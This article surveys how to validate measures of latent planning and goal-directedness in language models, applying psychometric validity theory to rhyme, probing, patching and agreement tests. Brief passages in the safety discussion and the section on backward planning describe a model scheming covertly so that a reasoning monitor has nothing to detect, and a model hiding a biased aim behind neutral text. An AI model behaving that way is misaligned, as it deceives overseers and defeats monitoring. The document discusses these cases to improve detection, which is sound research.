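# How to validate measures of latent planning and goal-directedness in neural networks

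## Background: planning in neural networks and what makes a measure valid

Latent planning is planning that a neural network does in its internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) without writing it out as text. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised around achieving a goal. Researchers cannot observe either property directly, so they infer both from the words a model produces, the probabilities it assigns to words, what they can decode from its activations, and what happens when they alter those activations. A model can pass one of these tests for planning and fail another, and researchers then have to decide which result to believe.

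Tests for planning can disagree in practice. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had language models from three families, at more than ten sizes, complete rhyming couplets. In all three families, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the end of the first line. But when they swapped those activations for others, they found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on the information. The first test alone would have suggested that planning is common, but after the second it looks rare.

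Planning, like intelligence and anxiety, cannot be observed directly. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how to validate measures of such things, and their theories of validity provide most of the tools for judging measures of planning, though some need to be adapted to networks.

### One couplet, two ways of writing it

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model answered with a line about hunger that ended in "a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic, the second line had to both rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after the mention of a carrot.

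*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways a model can produce such a line, improvisation and planning. An improvising model produces each word because it fits the words before it. Hunger follows naturally from grabbing a carrot, and "starving" follows from hunger. The model doesn't search for a rhyming noun until the last position, where the earlier words make "rabbit" easy to find. A planning model selects "rabbit" before the second line begins and produces the words about hunger because they lead to it.

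The couplet can be the same whether the model planned the rhyme or improvised it. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the Anthropic researchers had expected improvisation and found signs of planning only when they inspected the network's internals. A high rate of successful rhymes would not have settled whether the model planned, since rhyming does not demand much foresight. *What's the plan?* (2026) points out that earlier poetry generators did well with relatively simple tools.

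### How a language model produces text

A language model, as Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, defines the term for machine learning, is a system optimised to predict the next word in a sequence. In practice the units are tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities,

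$$p(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_i)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}.$$

A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, called the next-token distribution. A program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The model therefore writes one token at a time, whether it plans or not. Researchers disagree about what the network computes to produce each token.

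Practically all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer does two jobs: an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step processes each position on its own. In the notation of Ma and Rui, a model has $L$ layers, and $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,i}$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ at token position $i$, a list of $d$ numbers. Those numbers are activations. They change with every input, unlike the model's parameters, which training fixes once. A layer does not overwrite the hidden state it receives. It adds to it:

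$$\mathbf{h}_{\ell,i}=\mathbf{h}_{\ell-1,i}+\text{attention output}+\text{feed-forward output}.$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the sum at position $i$ into the scores for token $i+1$.

The architecture allows for planning. A network could write a representation of "rabbit" into the residual stream at the line break, and attention could retrieve it at each later position. But the network could also write the representation and never use it. Every hidden state has a layer and a position, so a researcher can specify exactly where a supposed plan is stored and test that location.

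Models being compared may differ in their training stage or their family. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests. A model family is a set of models that one developer builds to a common design in several sizes. For instance, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studies Qwen-3 models ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. A researcher can vary size within a family while keeping much else the same, but the training data, vocabulary and architecture may all differ between families.

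### Four kinds of measure

A behavioural measure is computed from the text or actions a model produces, such as the share of its couplets that rhyme. A distributional measure is computed from the model's probabilities over next tokens or actions, such as how much less likely "starving" becomes when the first line requires a different rhyme. A decoding measure scores how well a researcher can read information about future output from the activations, usually with a probe (a small classifier trained for that purpose). An intervention measure scores how the output changes when a researcher alters the activations by patching (copying in values from another run), steering (adding a vector that pushes towards a concept) or ablation (removing a component).

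Ma and Rui carefully distinguish their two results by name. A layer and position have a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe recovers the final rhyme there substantially better than at other positions. They are a "causally active planning site" only if replacing the hidden state there with one from a run with a different target rhyme substantially redirects the output. These definitions don't settle which of the two should be called planning.

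The choice has consequences for safety. One safeguard against a misbehaving AI system is a monitor that reads what the system writes, including its reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen warn that a model able to plan without verbalising the plan could scheme, or covertly pursue aims its operators do not share, and such a monitor would have nothing to detect. A measure that misses latent planning would falsely reassure operators, and one that finds it in every model would be little better, since operators could not use it to identify which model to worry about.

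### Constructs and the network of predictions

A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term construct validity while working, from 1950 to 1954, on what developers should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out the reasoning. Some tests can be checked against a criterion. For example, an employer can check whether scores on a block-manipulation test predict something the firm cares about, even though it has no interest in block manipulation itself. Anxiety has no such criterion. Psychiatrists' ratings, fidgeting and sweating palms are all imperfect signs of it, and none is obviously the standard for judging the others.

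Cronbach and Meehl call a postulated attribute a construct. It gets its meaning from what they call a nomological network, a system of laws that connect the construct to other constructs and to observable things. At least some of these laws must involve observable things for the construct to be scientific. To validate a test, researchers derive predictions from the network and check them. In Cronbach and Meehl's worked example, a test that may measure proneness to anxiety correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aim, which counts against the alternative interpretation that it measures academic ambition.

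They also considered what happens when two tests of one construct fail to correlate as expected. Either test may be at fault, or the investigator may have formulated the construct badly, and the correlation cannot show which. The same three explanations apply to the probing and patching results. The probe may be picking up information that the network never uses. The patch may be too crude, replacing one copy of a plan while other copies survive elsewhere in the network. Or "planning" may refer to two different things that need separate names.

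Better instruments can help even when there is no trusted standard at the start. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature. People first judged it by touch, and they had some reason to trust the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch. Its readings then proved more consistent than touch, were related in an orderly way to other quantities such as gas pressure, and eventually fitted into a theory of moving particles. The thermometer has since replaced touch as the standard. Rhyming behaviour might likewise serve as a first standard for latent planning, which better measures could later override.

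One case in their paper concerns planning. The psychologist Porteus found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain operations, although their scores on conventional verbal tests did not suffer, and he argued that the maze was therefore the better measure of "planfulness". The surgery was a drastic intervention, and the inference from it has a gap that will recur with networks. If damaging a part lowers a score, the score depends on that part, but researchers still have to show that the part does the planning.

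Cronbach and Meehl treat validity as a matter of degree, and correlations can sometimes put bounds on it. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two scores have in common. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 per cent of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the same test correlates .60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, 36 per cent is a lower bound on the relevant share. This bound is tentative because the overlap with the task might come from something other than creativity. The relevant share therefore seems to lie between 36 and 84 per cent.

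Researchers can validate a measure this way only if they share a nomological network, the theory that links a construct to other constructs and to observations. Suppose one psychologist counts only overt assault as aggression and another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggression will persuade the first that it does not. Researchers who disagree about whether decodable information amounts to a plan have the same problem, and more data from the same probe will not resolve their disagreement.

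### Agreement between different methods

Two probes that differ only in their random starting values will probably agree about a model, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are valid, because both would share any flaw in probing itself. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and treats agreement between methods as different as possible as evidence of validity. Reliability and validity lie on a continuum because methods can be more or less independent. Probing and patching are more independent than two probes, but both depend on the researcher having chosen the right layer and position. They are therefore less independent than patching and a count of rhymes.

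They treat every test as a "trait-method unit", whose score reflects both the trait and the procedure used to measure it. The part that comes from the procedure is method variance. One of their examples is a 1937 study that measured hunger and thirst in laboratory animals with two kinds of apparatus, an activity wheel and an obstruction box. In the wheel, hunger and thirst scores correlated .87, about as highly as each score correlated with its own repetition (.83 and .92). Hunger scores from the wheel and the box correlated only .48. The wheel results alone might have suggested a single general drive, but compared with the box results, they seem to largely reflect the wheel itself.

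A measure can fail by agreeing too closely with measures of other constructs. Campbell and Fiske therefore require discriminant validity, which is separation from those measures, as well as convergent validity, which is agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct. Their classic example of failure is a test of "social intelligence" whose parts correlated less with one another than with parts of a test of mental alertness. For language models, the obvious confound is size. Kearns found that the underlying abilities researchers extract from benchmark scores with standard statistical models are often proxies for the number of parameters. Four measures of planning that all rise with model size will agree with one another, even if none of them measures planning. Researchers can check for this with Campbell and Fiske's table of correlations, which includes several constructs,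 each measured by several methods.

### Whether the property has to exist

If larger models plan more, a rhyme score that rises with model size will correlate with planning. It will also correlate with vocabulary, general knowledge and training cost, so correlation alone cannot show which of these the score measures. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a stricter and simpler condition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. They therefore argue that validation research should study the processes by which the attribute affects scores, instead of how the attribute relates to other attributes.

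All four kinds of measure, including interventions, need evidence that they meet this causal standard. A patching experiment can show that a hidden state causes a change in the output, but Borsboom and colleagues ask whether planning causes the score. For example, a hidden state at the line break might carry only the general topic of the poem. Swapping it could change the last word by changing the topic, without involving any representation of that word. The patching score would be high even though planning played no part in it. A probe, however, could meet the standard if differences in planning cause differences in what it recovers.

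In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service defines validity as a judgement about how far evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores and the actions people base on it, not as a property of the test itself. The same score can therefore be valid for a modest claim and invalid for an ambitious one. For example, accurate probing supports the claim that information about the rhyme is present at the line break, but gives much weaker support to the claim that the model planned its line. Messick's judgement also includes the social consequences of using a test, which Borsboom's definition leaves out.

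Messick's account of how measures go wrong applies to neural networks almost unchanged. A test may be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, as a test based on couplets does by sampling only one small kind of planning. Scores may also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. A model that knows little about English pronunciation will fail at rhyme however well it plans, just as a poor reader may fail a history exam. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant difficulty. Construct-irrelevant easiness raises scores instead, as when a model has seen the couplet in training and finishes it from memory.

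The disagreement between Borsboom and Messick matters less in practice than it might seem, because Messick also thought that directly studying the processes behind responses could provide possibly the most illuminating evidence. Researchers who study networks can record every activation, repeat a run exactly and change one hidden state at a time, which no psychologist can do with a person. For latent planning, Borsboom's causal standard seems the right one to aim for, because the claim is about something inside the network that produces later words. Goal-directedness is harder because it may turn out to be a pattern in behaviour with no single inner source. Researchers using Borsboom's definition would then still have to say what exists and causes the scores, while Messick could accept a score that supported sound conclusions about what the system will do.

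Construct validity theory is still changing. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes replacing nomological networks with theories that researchers judge by how well they explain. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists ever did what Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### How often AI researchers check

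*Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies measurement theory to systems that generate language. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, resembles an exam, and a model's observed score is its true score plus error. Random error limits reliability but averages out over repeated tests, while systematic error damages validity and repetition does not remove it. Repeating a planning test many times therefore makes its score more precise even if the test measures something other than planning.

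*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how often developers examine validity. The team started with 46,114 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, published from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. A language model screened out most of the remainder, and 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 articles that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was said to measure, its tasks, its scoring method and its authors' conclusions.

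Of the 445 articles, 53.4 per cent offered some evidence of construct validity. The standard was lenient enough that an argument that the design better captured users' intentions could count. Only 35.2 per cent compared the benchmark with others aimed at similar phenomena, the minimum needed to check convergent validity, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Most articles (78.2 per cent) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions to be contested.

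These percentages are less reliable than their decimals suggest, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement beyond chance averaged .524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Benchmarks mostly measure behaviour, so the review doesn't directly show how well researchers validate probes or patching experiments. Some groups have since begun to run the missing comparisons. For example, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) assesses the convergent and discriminant validity of 56 benchmarks.

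The first of Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations is that developers should define precisely what they mean to measure, say what they are leaving out, and measure any sub-components separately. Where no agreed definition exists, they suggest that developers also say what the phenomenon is not. For example, they say that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. The same rule would exclude reciting a memorised couplet from a definition of planning.

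## Deciding what counts as planning and as goal-directedness

Since 2025, five groups of researchers have each defined latent planning in their own way, and a model can satisfy one definition while failing another. Hanna and Ameisen explain theirs with a sentence on which all five can be compared. Given the words "The capital of Texas", a language model produces "is" and then "Austin". Suppose that researchers examine the activations and establish three facts:

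- A probe can read "Austin" from the hidden state at "Texas", before the model has produced "is".
- Ablating the representation of "Austin" at that position stops the model from producing the word later.
- The model produces "is" either way, because "is" follows "The capital of Texas" whatever the capital happens to be.

Whether the model planned to say "Austin" now depends entirely on the definition.

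### Five definitions of latent planning

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the loosest definition. It counts a model as having planned its response if a probe can predict an attribute of the response from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, and does so better than a trivial guess would. The attribute could be the response's length, the animal in a story or the final answer to a question, but it must be global, meaning that the first token of the response does not settle it. In the Texas sentence the first token is "is", which reveals nothing about the city, so "Austin" qualifies and, by this definition, the model planned to say it.

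Hanna and Ameisen object that a model can have a predictable future without planning, and give the example of one that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Dong and colleagues could reply that their definition already excludes this case because the first number determines the rest. A better example is a program that answers every message with "You wrote" and then repeats the message. Its first words are always the same and its input determines the rest, so a probe could predict the rest from the input even though the program plans nothing. Dong and colleagues also count whether an answer will be correct as an attribute that a model can plan. But a probe that predicts mistakes is more likely to have detected that a question is hard than that the model plans to answer it wrongly.

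Ma and Rui's weaker term, the planning-compatible representation, also requires a comparison between positions. If the term is applied to cities instead of rhymes, whether the hidden state at "Texas" qualifies depends on which other positions the researcher compares it with. The hidden state at "is" will probably reveal "Austin" at least as well, since the model is about to produce that word.

Their stricter term, the causally active planning site, has a different problem, which is that a position can qualify even if the model hasn't planned anything there. If a researcher replaces the hidden state at "Texas" with one from "The capital of Ohio", the model will presumably output "Columbus", so the position qualifies. But the new hidden state contains "Ohio" as well as any early trace of "Columbus", and the model may not work out the capital until it has to output it. In couplets, Ma and Rui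 avoid this problem by comparing the rhyme word with the line break after it. A patch at the line break changes something the model has computed from the rhyme word, rather than the word it has read. The Texas sentence is too short to have such a position.

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The forward condition is that an internal representation causes the model to produce a specific token or concept at least two positions ahead. The backward condition is that the same representation also causes the model to produce a context that the token fits. The Texas sentence meets the forward condition but not the backward one, because "is" does not depend on "Austin". They contrast it with "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should complete with "an accountant". The article depends on the noun, so if a representation of "accountant" makes the model write "an"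 instead of "a", both conditions hold.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues use the same two terms in *What's the plan?* but define them more loosely. Forward planning only requires an early representation that encodes properties of the later word, and backward planning is the use of that representation to generate the words in between. Planning is successful only if the representation also contributes causally to the later word and the words in between make that word more likely. Unlike Hanna and Ameisen's definition, these definitions allow for a plan that fails, for instance when a model prepares for "rabbit" but then chooses words that make that word less likely.

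In the Texas sentence, "is" makes "Austin" more likely than "has" would. But the model's representation of "Austin" did not cause it to write "is", so Maar and colleagues would find no backward planning. A researcher who checked only the likelihoods would wrongly count the sentence as backward planning.

The most detailed definition is the one that Nainani and colleagues give in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They work with latents from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into many features, few of them active at once, that often correspond to recognisable concepts. A latent counts as a planning feature if it meets two criteria. The first is future-token encoding: when researchers project the latent's direction onto the vocabulary, a token that the model will produce later must rank among the top $K$. The second is precursor influence.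 Researchers subtract the latent's direction from the activations at an early position and let the model write again from there. Three things must then happen:

1. The next token, $y_n$, changes.
2. At least one token between $y_n$ and the future token $y_m$ changes.
3. The future token $y_m$ disappears from the output.

A latent counts as "planning" if it meets both criteria, as "improvisation" if it encodes the future token but has its effect only at the step just before that token, and as "neither" if it encodes no future token. The verdict is "can't say" if the future token already appears in the prompt, since the model may just be attending to it, or if steering makes the output nonsensical.

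The Texas sentence cannot count as planning under Nainani and colleagues' definition, however the experiment turns out. If $y_n$ is "is" and $y_m$ is "Austin", no token lies between them, so nothing can satisfy the second requirement. Nainani and colleagues would label the "Austin" latents as improvisation. "An accountant" fails in the same way when the noun is a single token, because the noun directly follows the article. Their definition therefore excludes Hanna and Ameisen's simplest case of planning. Anyone who compares results from the two papers has to drop the requirement about intermediate tokens or use only examples with longer gaps between $y_n$ and $y_m$.

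Because Nainani and colleagues' definition requires the next token to change, it also makes planning a property of single predictions. In the carrot couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", but when the Anthropic researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The first three words stayed the same, so by this definition the model was planning "rabbit" when it predicted "like", but not when it predicted "His", "hunger" or "was". A claim that a model plans therefore needs a further rule for combining the results from single predictions.

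| Definition | Must the early representation affect the later word? | Must it affect the words between? | Verdict on "The capital of Texas is Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | No | No | Planning |
| Ma and Rui, planning-compatible representation | No | No | Depends on which positions the researcher compares |
| Ma and Rui, causally active planning site | Yes | No | Passes |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Yes | Yes, and they must fit the later word | Forward planning only, so not latent planning |
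| Maar and colleagues | Yes, for success | Yes, and for success they must make the later word likelier | Forward planning only, so not successful |
| Nainani and colleagues | Yes, it must disappear | Yes, but any change will do | Improvisation |

The definitions differ most over the words leading up to the later word. Nainani and colleagues accept any change in these words as evidence of planning, but subtracting a strong direction from the activations may change the text for reasons unrelated to the later word. Hanna and Ameisen's condition is better in this respect, although they admit it is harder to quantify because most contexts permit many words.

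Requiring preparation can also exclude choices that a model made in advance. Hanna and Ameisen discuss a story in which "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage. "Small" and "curious" suit almost any animal, so they think it unlikely that the model planned for the fox. But a model could still have chosen the fox before the sentence began and had no need to prepare for it. Similarly, a model could settle early on a biased recommendation and write neutral text until it gets there. A test for backward planning would miss that model, although someone looking for hidden aims would want to detect it.

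It therefore seems best to report separately whether information about the later word is readable, whether that information causes the later word, and whether it shapes the words between. Only the last two results concern planning, and a single yes or no would hide which of the three were found.

### How planning differs from goal-directedness

A system can pursue a goal without planning. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, describe a mouse at the centre of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese gets the highest possible score on their measure. But the mouse makes only one move, so it has nothing to plan, and a reflex that turned it towards the smell would score just as well.

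Psychologists would hesitate to call the reflex goal-directed. They usually distinguish habitual and reflexive behaviour, which is automatic and fairly insensitive to the value of its outcome, from goal-directed behaviour, which involves selecting actions according to their outcomes (summarised in Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*). An experimenter can tell them apart by making the outcome worthless and seeing whether the behaviour stops. A mouse that still runs to the cheese when it no longer wants any is probably following a habit. MacDermott and colleagues' one-move example cannot reveal the difference because it has a single fixed reward.

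A system can also plan without having a lasting goal. If Claude chose "rabbit" at the start of the line, the plan was complete six or seven words later. The couplet doesn't show whether the model would work around an obstacle to reach a rhyme, or return to rhyming after an interruption. Even excellent causal evidence that a model planned a word is therefore weak evidence about goals.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, treat planning as one ingredient of goal-directedness, which they think arises from the interaction of beliefs, planning and action selection. They had a language model navigate a grid to a goal square. They compared its moves with the best possible moves, and separately trained probes to read its upcoming moves and its beliefs about the grid. Measuring beliefs separately from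 behaviour is useful because an agent may head efficiently for the place where it wrongly believes the goal to be, and its moves then look poor on the true map even though they make sense given its beliefs.

Planning and goal-directedness should still be related. In a maze where the direct route leads to a dead end, a system that cannot look ahead will often fail, so measures of the two should agree more there than in a one-move task. If the measures agree equally well in both tasks, they are more likely to be tracking general competence.

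### Rival definitions of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing goals to a system is justified when it helps predict the system's behaviour. In their account, a system is goal-directed towards a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome, to the extent that its behaviour can be predicted well by assuming that it optimises that function. A mouse that always avoids the cheese therefore scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither behaviour is likely to be an accident, and they note that a researcher could give the score for avoidance a negative sign.

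Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, also start from Dennett, but they do not name the goal beforehand. They consider whether a policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions, looks near-optimal for some reward. This test alone would not distinguish between policies, because any behaviour is optimal for a reward given only for that behaviour. Xu and Rivera therefore compare the probability of drawing the policy at random with the probability of getting it by first drawing a reward and then finding a good policy for it. They give particular weight to sparse rewards, which are given in only a few states. Doing well on these usually requires looking many steps ahead, so of the three definitions this is the closest to planning.

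Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They compare a model's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its capabilities. In their view, earlier definitions confuse willingness with skill. For example, a model that builds a short tower because it measures blocks badly may be trying as hard as one that builds a tall tower.

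The same mouse can get quite different scores under different measures. If it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, it scores 0.19 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, out of a maximum of 0.69 for this task. Everitt and colleagues would call it fully goal-directed if 80 per cent is the most that its abilities allow. Their definition suits a developer who suspects that a model is not using its full abilities on the task it was given. It is less useful to someone who fears that a model has a goal nobody gave it, because the definition requires a stated goal. MacDermott and colleagues' method can search a whole class of utility functions, and Xu and Rivera's requires no stated goal.

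Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that such methods measure goal-directedness objectively. If a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, random wandering is as good as any strategy for reaching it. Whether the mouse counts as goal-directed then depends on how the researcher models its choices. Goals also vary in how specific they are. For example, a tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. If there is a second mouse whose moves depend on the first, the calculation soon becomes intractable. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

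Rajcic and Søgaard's argument is strong against a score with no goal attached, but weaker against a comparison between stated alternatives. To test whether the tennis player cares about the margin, a researcher can offer the player a chance to widen it at some risk of losing the match, and other people can check what the player does. Behaviour can separate two goals only in situations where they would lead to different actions, so the researcher needs to name the rival goals and find those situations in advance. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that this becomes hard outside small, well-defined tasks.

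### One cause behind many scores, or a composite

Once the construct has a definition, researchers must say how it relates to its indicators, the scores they will actually collect. In a reflective construct, one underlying property causes all the indicators. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write this as

$$x_i=\nu_i+\lambda_i\,\xi+\varepsilon_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is an indicator, $\xi$ is the construct, $\nu_i$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_i$ is error. The loading $\lambda_i$ expresses how strongly the indicator depends on the construct. If the errors are independent of the construct and of one another, then for any two indicators

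$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,x_j)=\lambda_i\lambda_j\,\mathrm{Var}(\xi).$$

The indicators of a reflective construct should therefore correlate. With standardised scores and loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, the correlation should be 0.48. But if every model in the sample plans about equally well, $\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$ is close to zero and even two good measures will hardly correlate, so the sample has to include models that differ in how well they plan.

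In a formative construct the indicators make up the construct:

$$\eta=\tau+\sum_i\gamma_i\,y_i+\delta .$$

Here $\eta$ is the sum of the indicators $y_i$, each multiplied by a weight $\gamma_i$, plus a constant $\tau$ and a remainder $\delta$ for whatever the indicators leave out. Without the remainder, the sum is a composite. The equation places no condition on how the indicators relate to one another. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* calls this approach "measurement by fiat" and gives the example of professional accreditation. An authority decides what accreditation requires, and those requirements can be valid even if people who meet one are no more likely to meet another.

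Reflective and formative constructs call for different checks. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, notes that dropping one reflective indicator may reduce reliability somewhat but leaves the construct's meaning largely intact, whereas dropping a formative one can change what the score measures. He also warns that a correlation between indicators does not prove they have a common cause, since a shared method or wording can also make them correlate.

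*Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) calls a reflective model structural if the indicators relate to other things only through the underlying property. Under this stronger model, each indicator's covariance with an outside outcome should be proportional to its loading. For example, if patching scores covary twice as strongly as probing scores with the coherence of long stories, they should also covary twice as strongly with success at planning code. If the ratio differs between outcomes, a single property can't fully explain the covariances.

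Whether latent planning is a reflective construct depends on how broadly it is defined. Patching and steering experiments that test forward planning for the same words should share a cause, so their scores should correlate. Forward and backward planning are less closely related. Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires both, so a model with only one does not meet it, and a low correlation between the two would not refute the definition. Their results also suggest that models learn to plan separately for different tasks, starting with common ones, so an average over articles, couplets and code may be a composite of separate abilities. That average could still be a useful summary, but it would not support the claim that some models have a general ability to plan.

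Goal-directedness can also be treated as either a composite or a single disposition. Arghal and colleagues' mixture of beliefs, planning and action selection is most naturally read as a composite. Everitt and colleagues found fairly consistent scores across tasks, which fits a single disposition, but all of their main tasks involved arranging blocks, so the shared setting may explain part of the consistency.

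Theorists disagree about whether a formative score measures anything. According to *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs*, most writers now deny that it has empirical meaning, with Bollen and Diamantopoulos among the exceptions. Borsboom also requires the attribute to cause the scores, a condition that fits only reflective models. For a claim about what happens inside a network, the reflective model is the one worth testing, because it can turn out to be false.

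### Predictions to fix before collecting data

Models are likely to pass many published tests whether or not they have the property being tested. Sühr and colleagues discuss studies that give language models a human personality test and find that their average scores resemble those of people. Human averages lie near the middle of the scale, and some of the questions are reverse-scored, so a model that gives the same answer to every question will also score near the middle, whether or not it has a personality. Similarly, a probe may recover the rhyme from a line break even if the model doesn't use that information, since any model that attends to the rhyme word may copy it there.

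Several of the definitions also include criteria or settings that researchers could adjust after seeing the results. Ma and Rui require a "substantial" difference, Dong and colleagues require a non-trivial prediction, and Nainani and colleagues require a value of $K$ and a steering strength. Researchers should set these thresholds and values in advance, and decide whether they will compare models or prompts. They also need enough measures, because the basic factor model in Kearns assumes more measures than constructs. One probing score and one patching score therefore cannot support separate conclusions about forward and backward planning.

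| Claim | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The activations carry information about a later word | A probe reads the word better from the activations than from the text of the prompt alone | The prompt's text does equally well |
| Forward planning | Altering the early representation replaces or removes the later word | The word survives, even after researchers alter copies elsewhere in the network |
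| Backward planning | The alteration also changes the words between, and the original words made the later word likelier | The words between stay the same, or lead to the later word no better than their replacements |
| Goal-directedness towards a named goal | Behaviour changes when the outcome loses its value or an obstacle blocks the usual route | A system able to adapt carries on as before |
| Several measures reflect one construct | Their scores correlate across models that differ in planning, beyond what general ability explains | The correlations vanish once researchers account for general ability |
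| Planning and goal-directedness are distinct | Some systems score high on one and low on the other | Measures of the two correlate as highly as repeated measures of either one |

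## Measuring planning from text and token probabilities

Some measures of planning need only the text a model writes and the probabilities it assigns to each next token. They take little compute and work on almost any open model, but each depends on an assumption about what a model that does not plan would have written.

### Rhymes, articles and verbs

The simplest score is the share of couplets that rhyme. In *What's the plan?*, Maar and colleagues chose ten rhyme families, which are sets of rhyming words such as "king" and "ring". They gave each model 20 first lines per family and sampled 50 second lines for each, so each family's score is based on 1,000 couplets. Hanna and Ameisen generated one second line for each of 985 first lines, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. They checked the rhymes in a pronouncing dictionary.

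These choices affect the score. Hanna and Ameisen's strict rule rejects "craze" and "page", and when they accepted a matching vowel instead, Qwen-3 14B's score rose from about 60 to about 80 per cent. Greedy decoding hides near misses, because a model that assigns a probability of 45 per cent to a rhyming word and 50 per cent to some other word always fails, whereas with sampling it would succeed almost half the time. The prompt matters too. Jacopin (2026) found in *Planning or Improvisation?* that small base models never rhymed on bare prompts but reached 78 per cent when they had the opening lines of a poem to continue, so a low rhyme rate may only mean that the model did not recognise the task.

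Models also produce endings from a given rhyme family by chance. In one of Jacopin's experiments, the prompts called for rhymes with "about", and the score counted lines that ended in the "around" rhyme family. The two families share a vowel, and one model produced 21 such endings in 720 lines without any intervention. When Jacopin injected "around" at the line break, the count rose to 38. But the injection's main effect was to make "around" the first word of the line, which happened in 703 of 720 lines, and a line that repeated the word at the end counted as a success. When lines where the word came earlier are excluded, the count is 20 without the injection and 4 with it. Jacopin chose this recount after seeing the data, so it is exploratory, but anyone who scores steered text should run the same check.

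Agreement tests require much less of a model than writing a couplet does. The model has to choose an article or verb that fits a word it has not yet written, such as "an" before "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen's English article test has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 353 of which call for "a". A model that always writes "a", as their smallest models did, would be right 77 per cent of the time, so they score the two articles separately.

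A model that writes the wrong article or verb may still have the later word available. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", small models tended to continue with "are 1", with the right number but the wrong verb. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb to the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, these models often changed the number to fit it instead. So when a verb and a number agree in the finished text, either may have determined the other.

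A model might also pass without representing the later word, if it has learned that descriptions of financial work tend to precede "an". Maar and colleagues tested a similar possibility on Gemma 3 27B, with a question about seven keys of which four were lost. Steering at the question mark made the model write "is" in 93 per cent of cases and "1" in 58 per cent. When they typed "is" into the prompt instead, the model never wrote "1", so the verb alone had not produced the number. This is decent evidence that the model planned its answer on that prompt, but obtaining it required an intervention. The check would also be less informative for the larger Qwen-3 models, since a wrong verb alone can change their number.

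Results also depend on how familiar a model is with the kind of sentence being tested. Among Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found that base versions did slightly better on the article test and instruction-tuned versions did much better on the verb test. They attribute this to training data, since the verb test involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises.

### Refilling the last word

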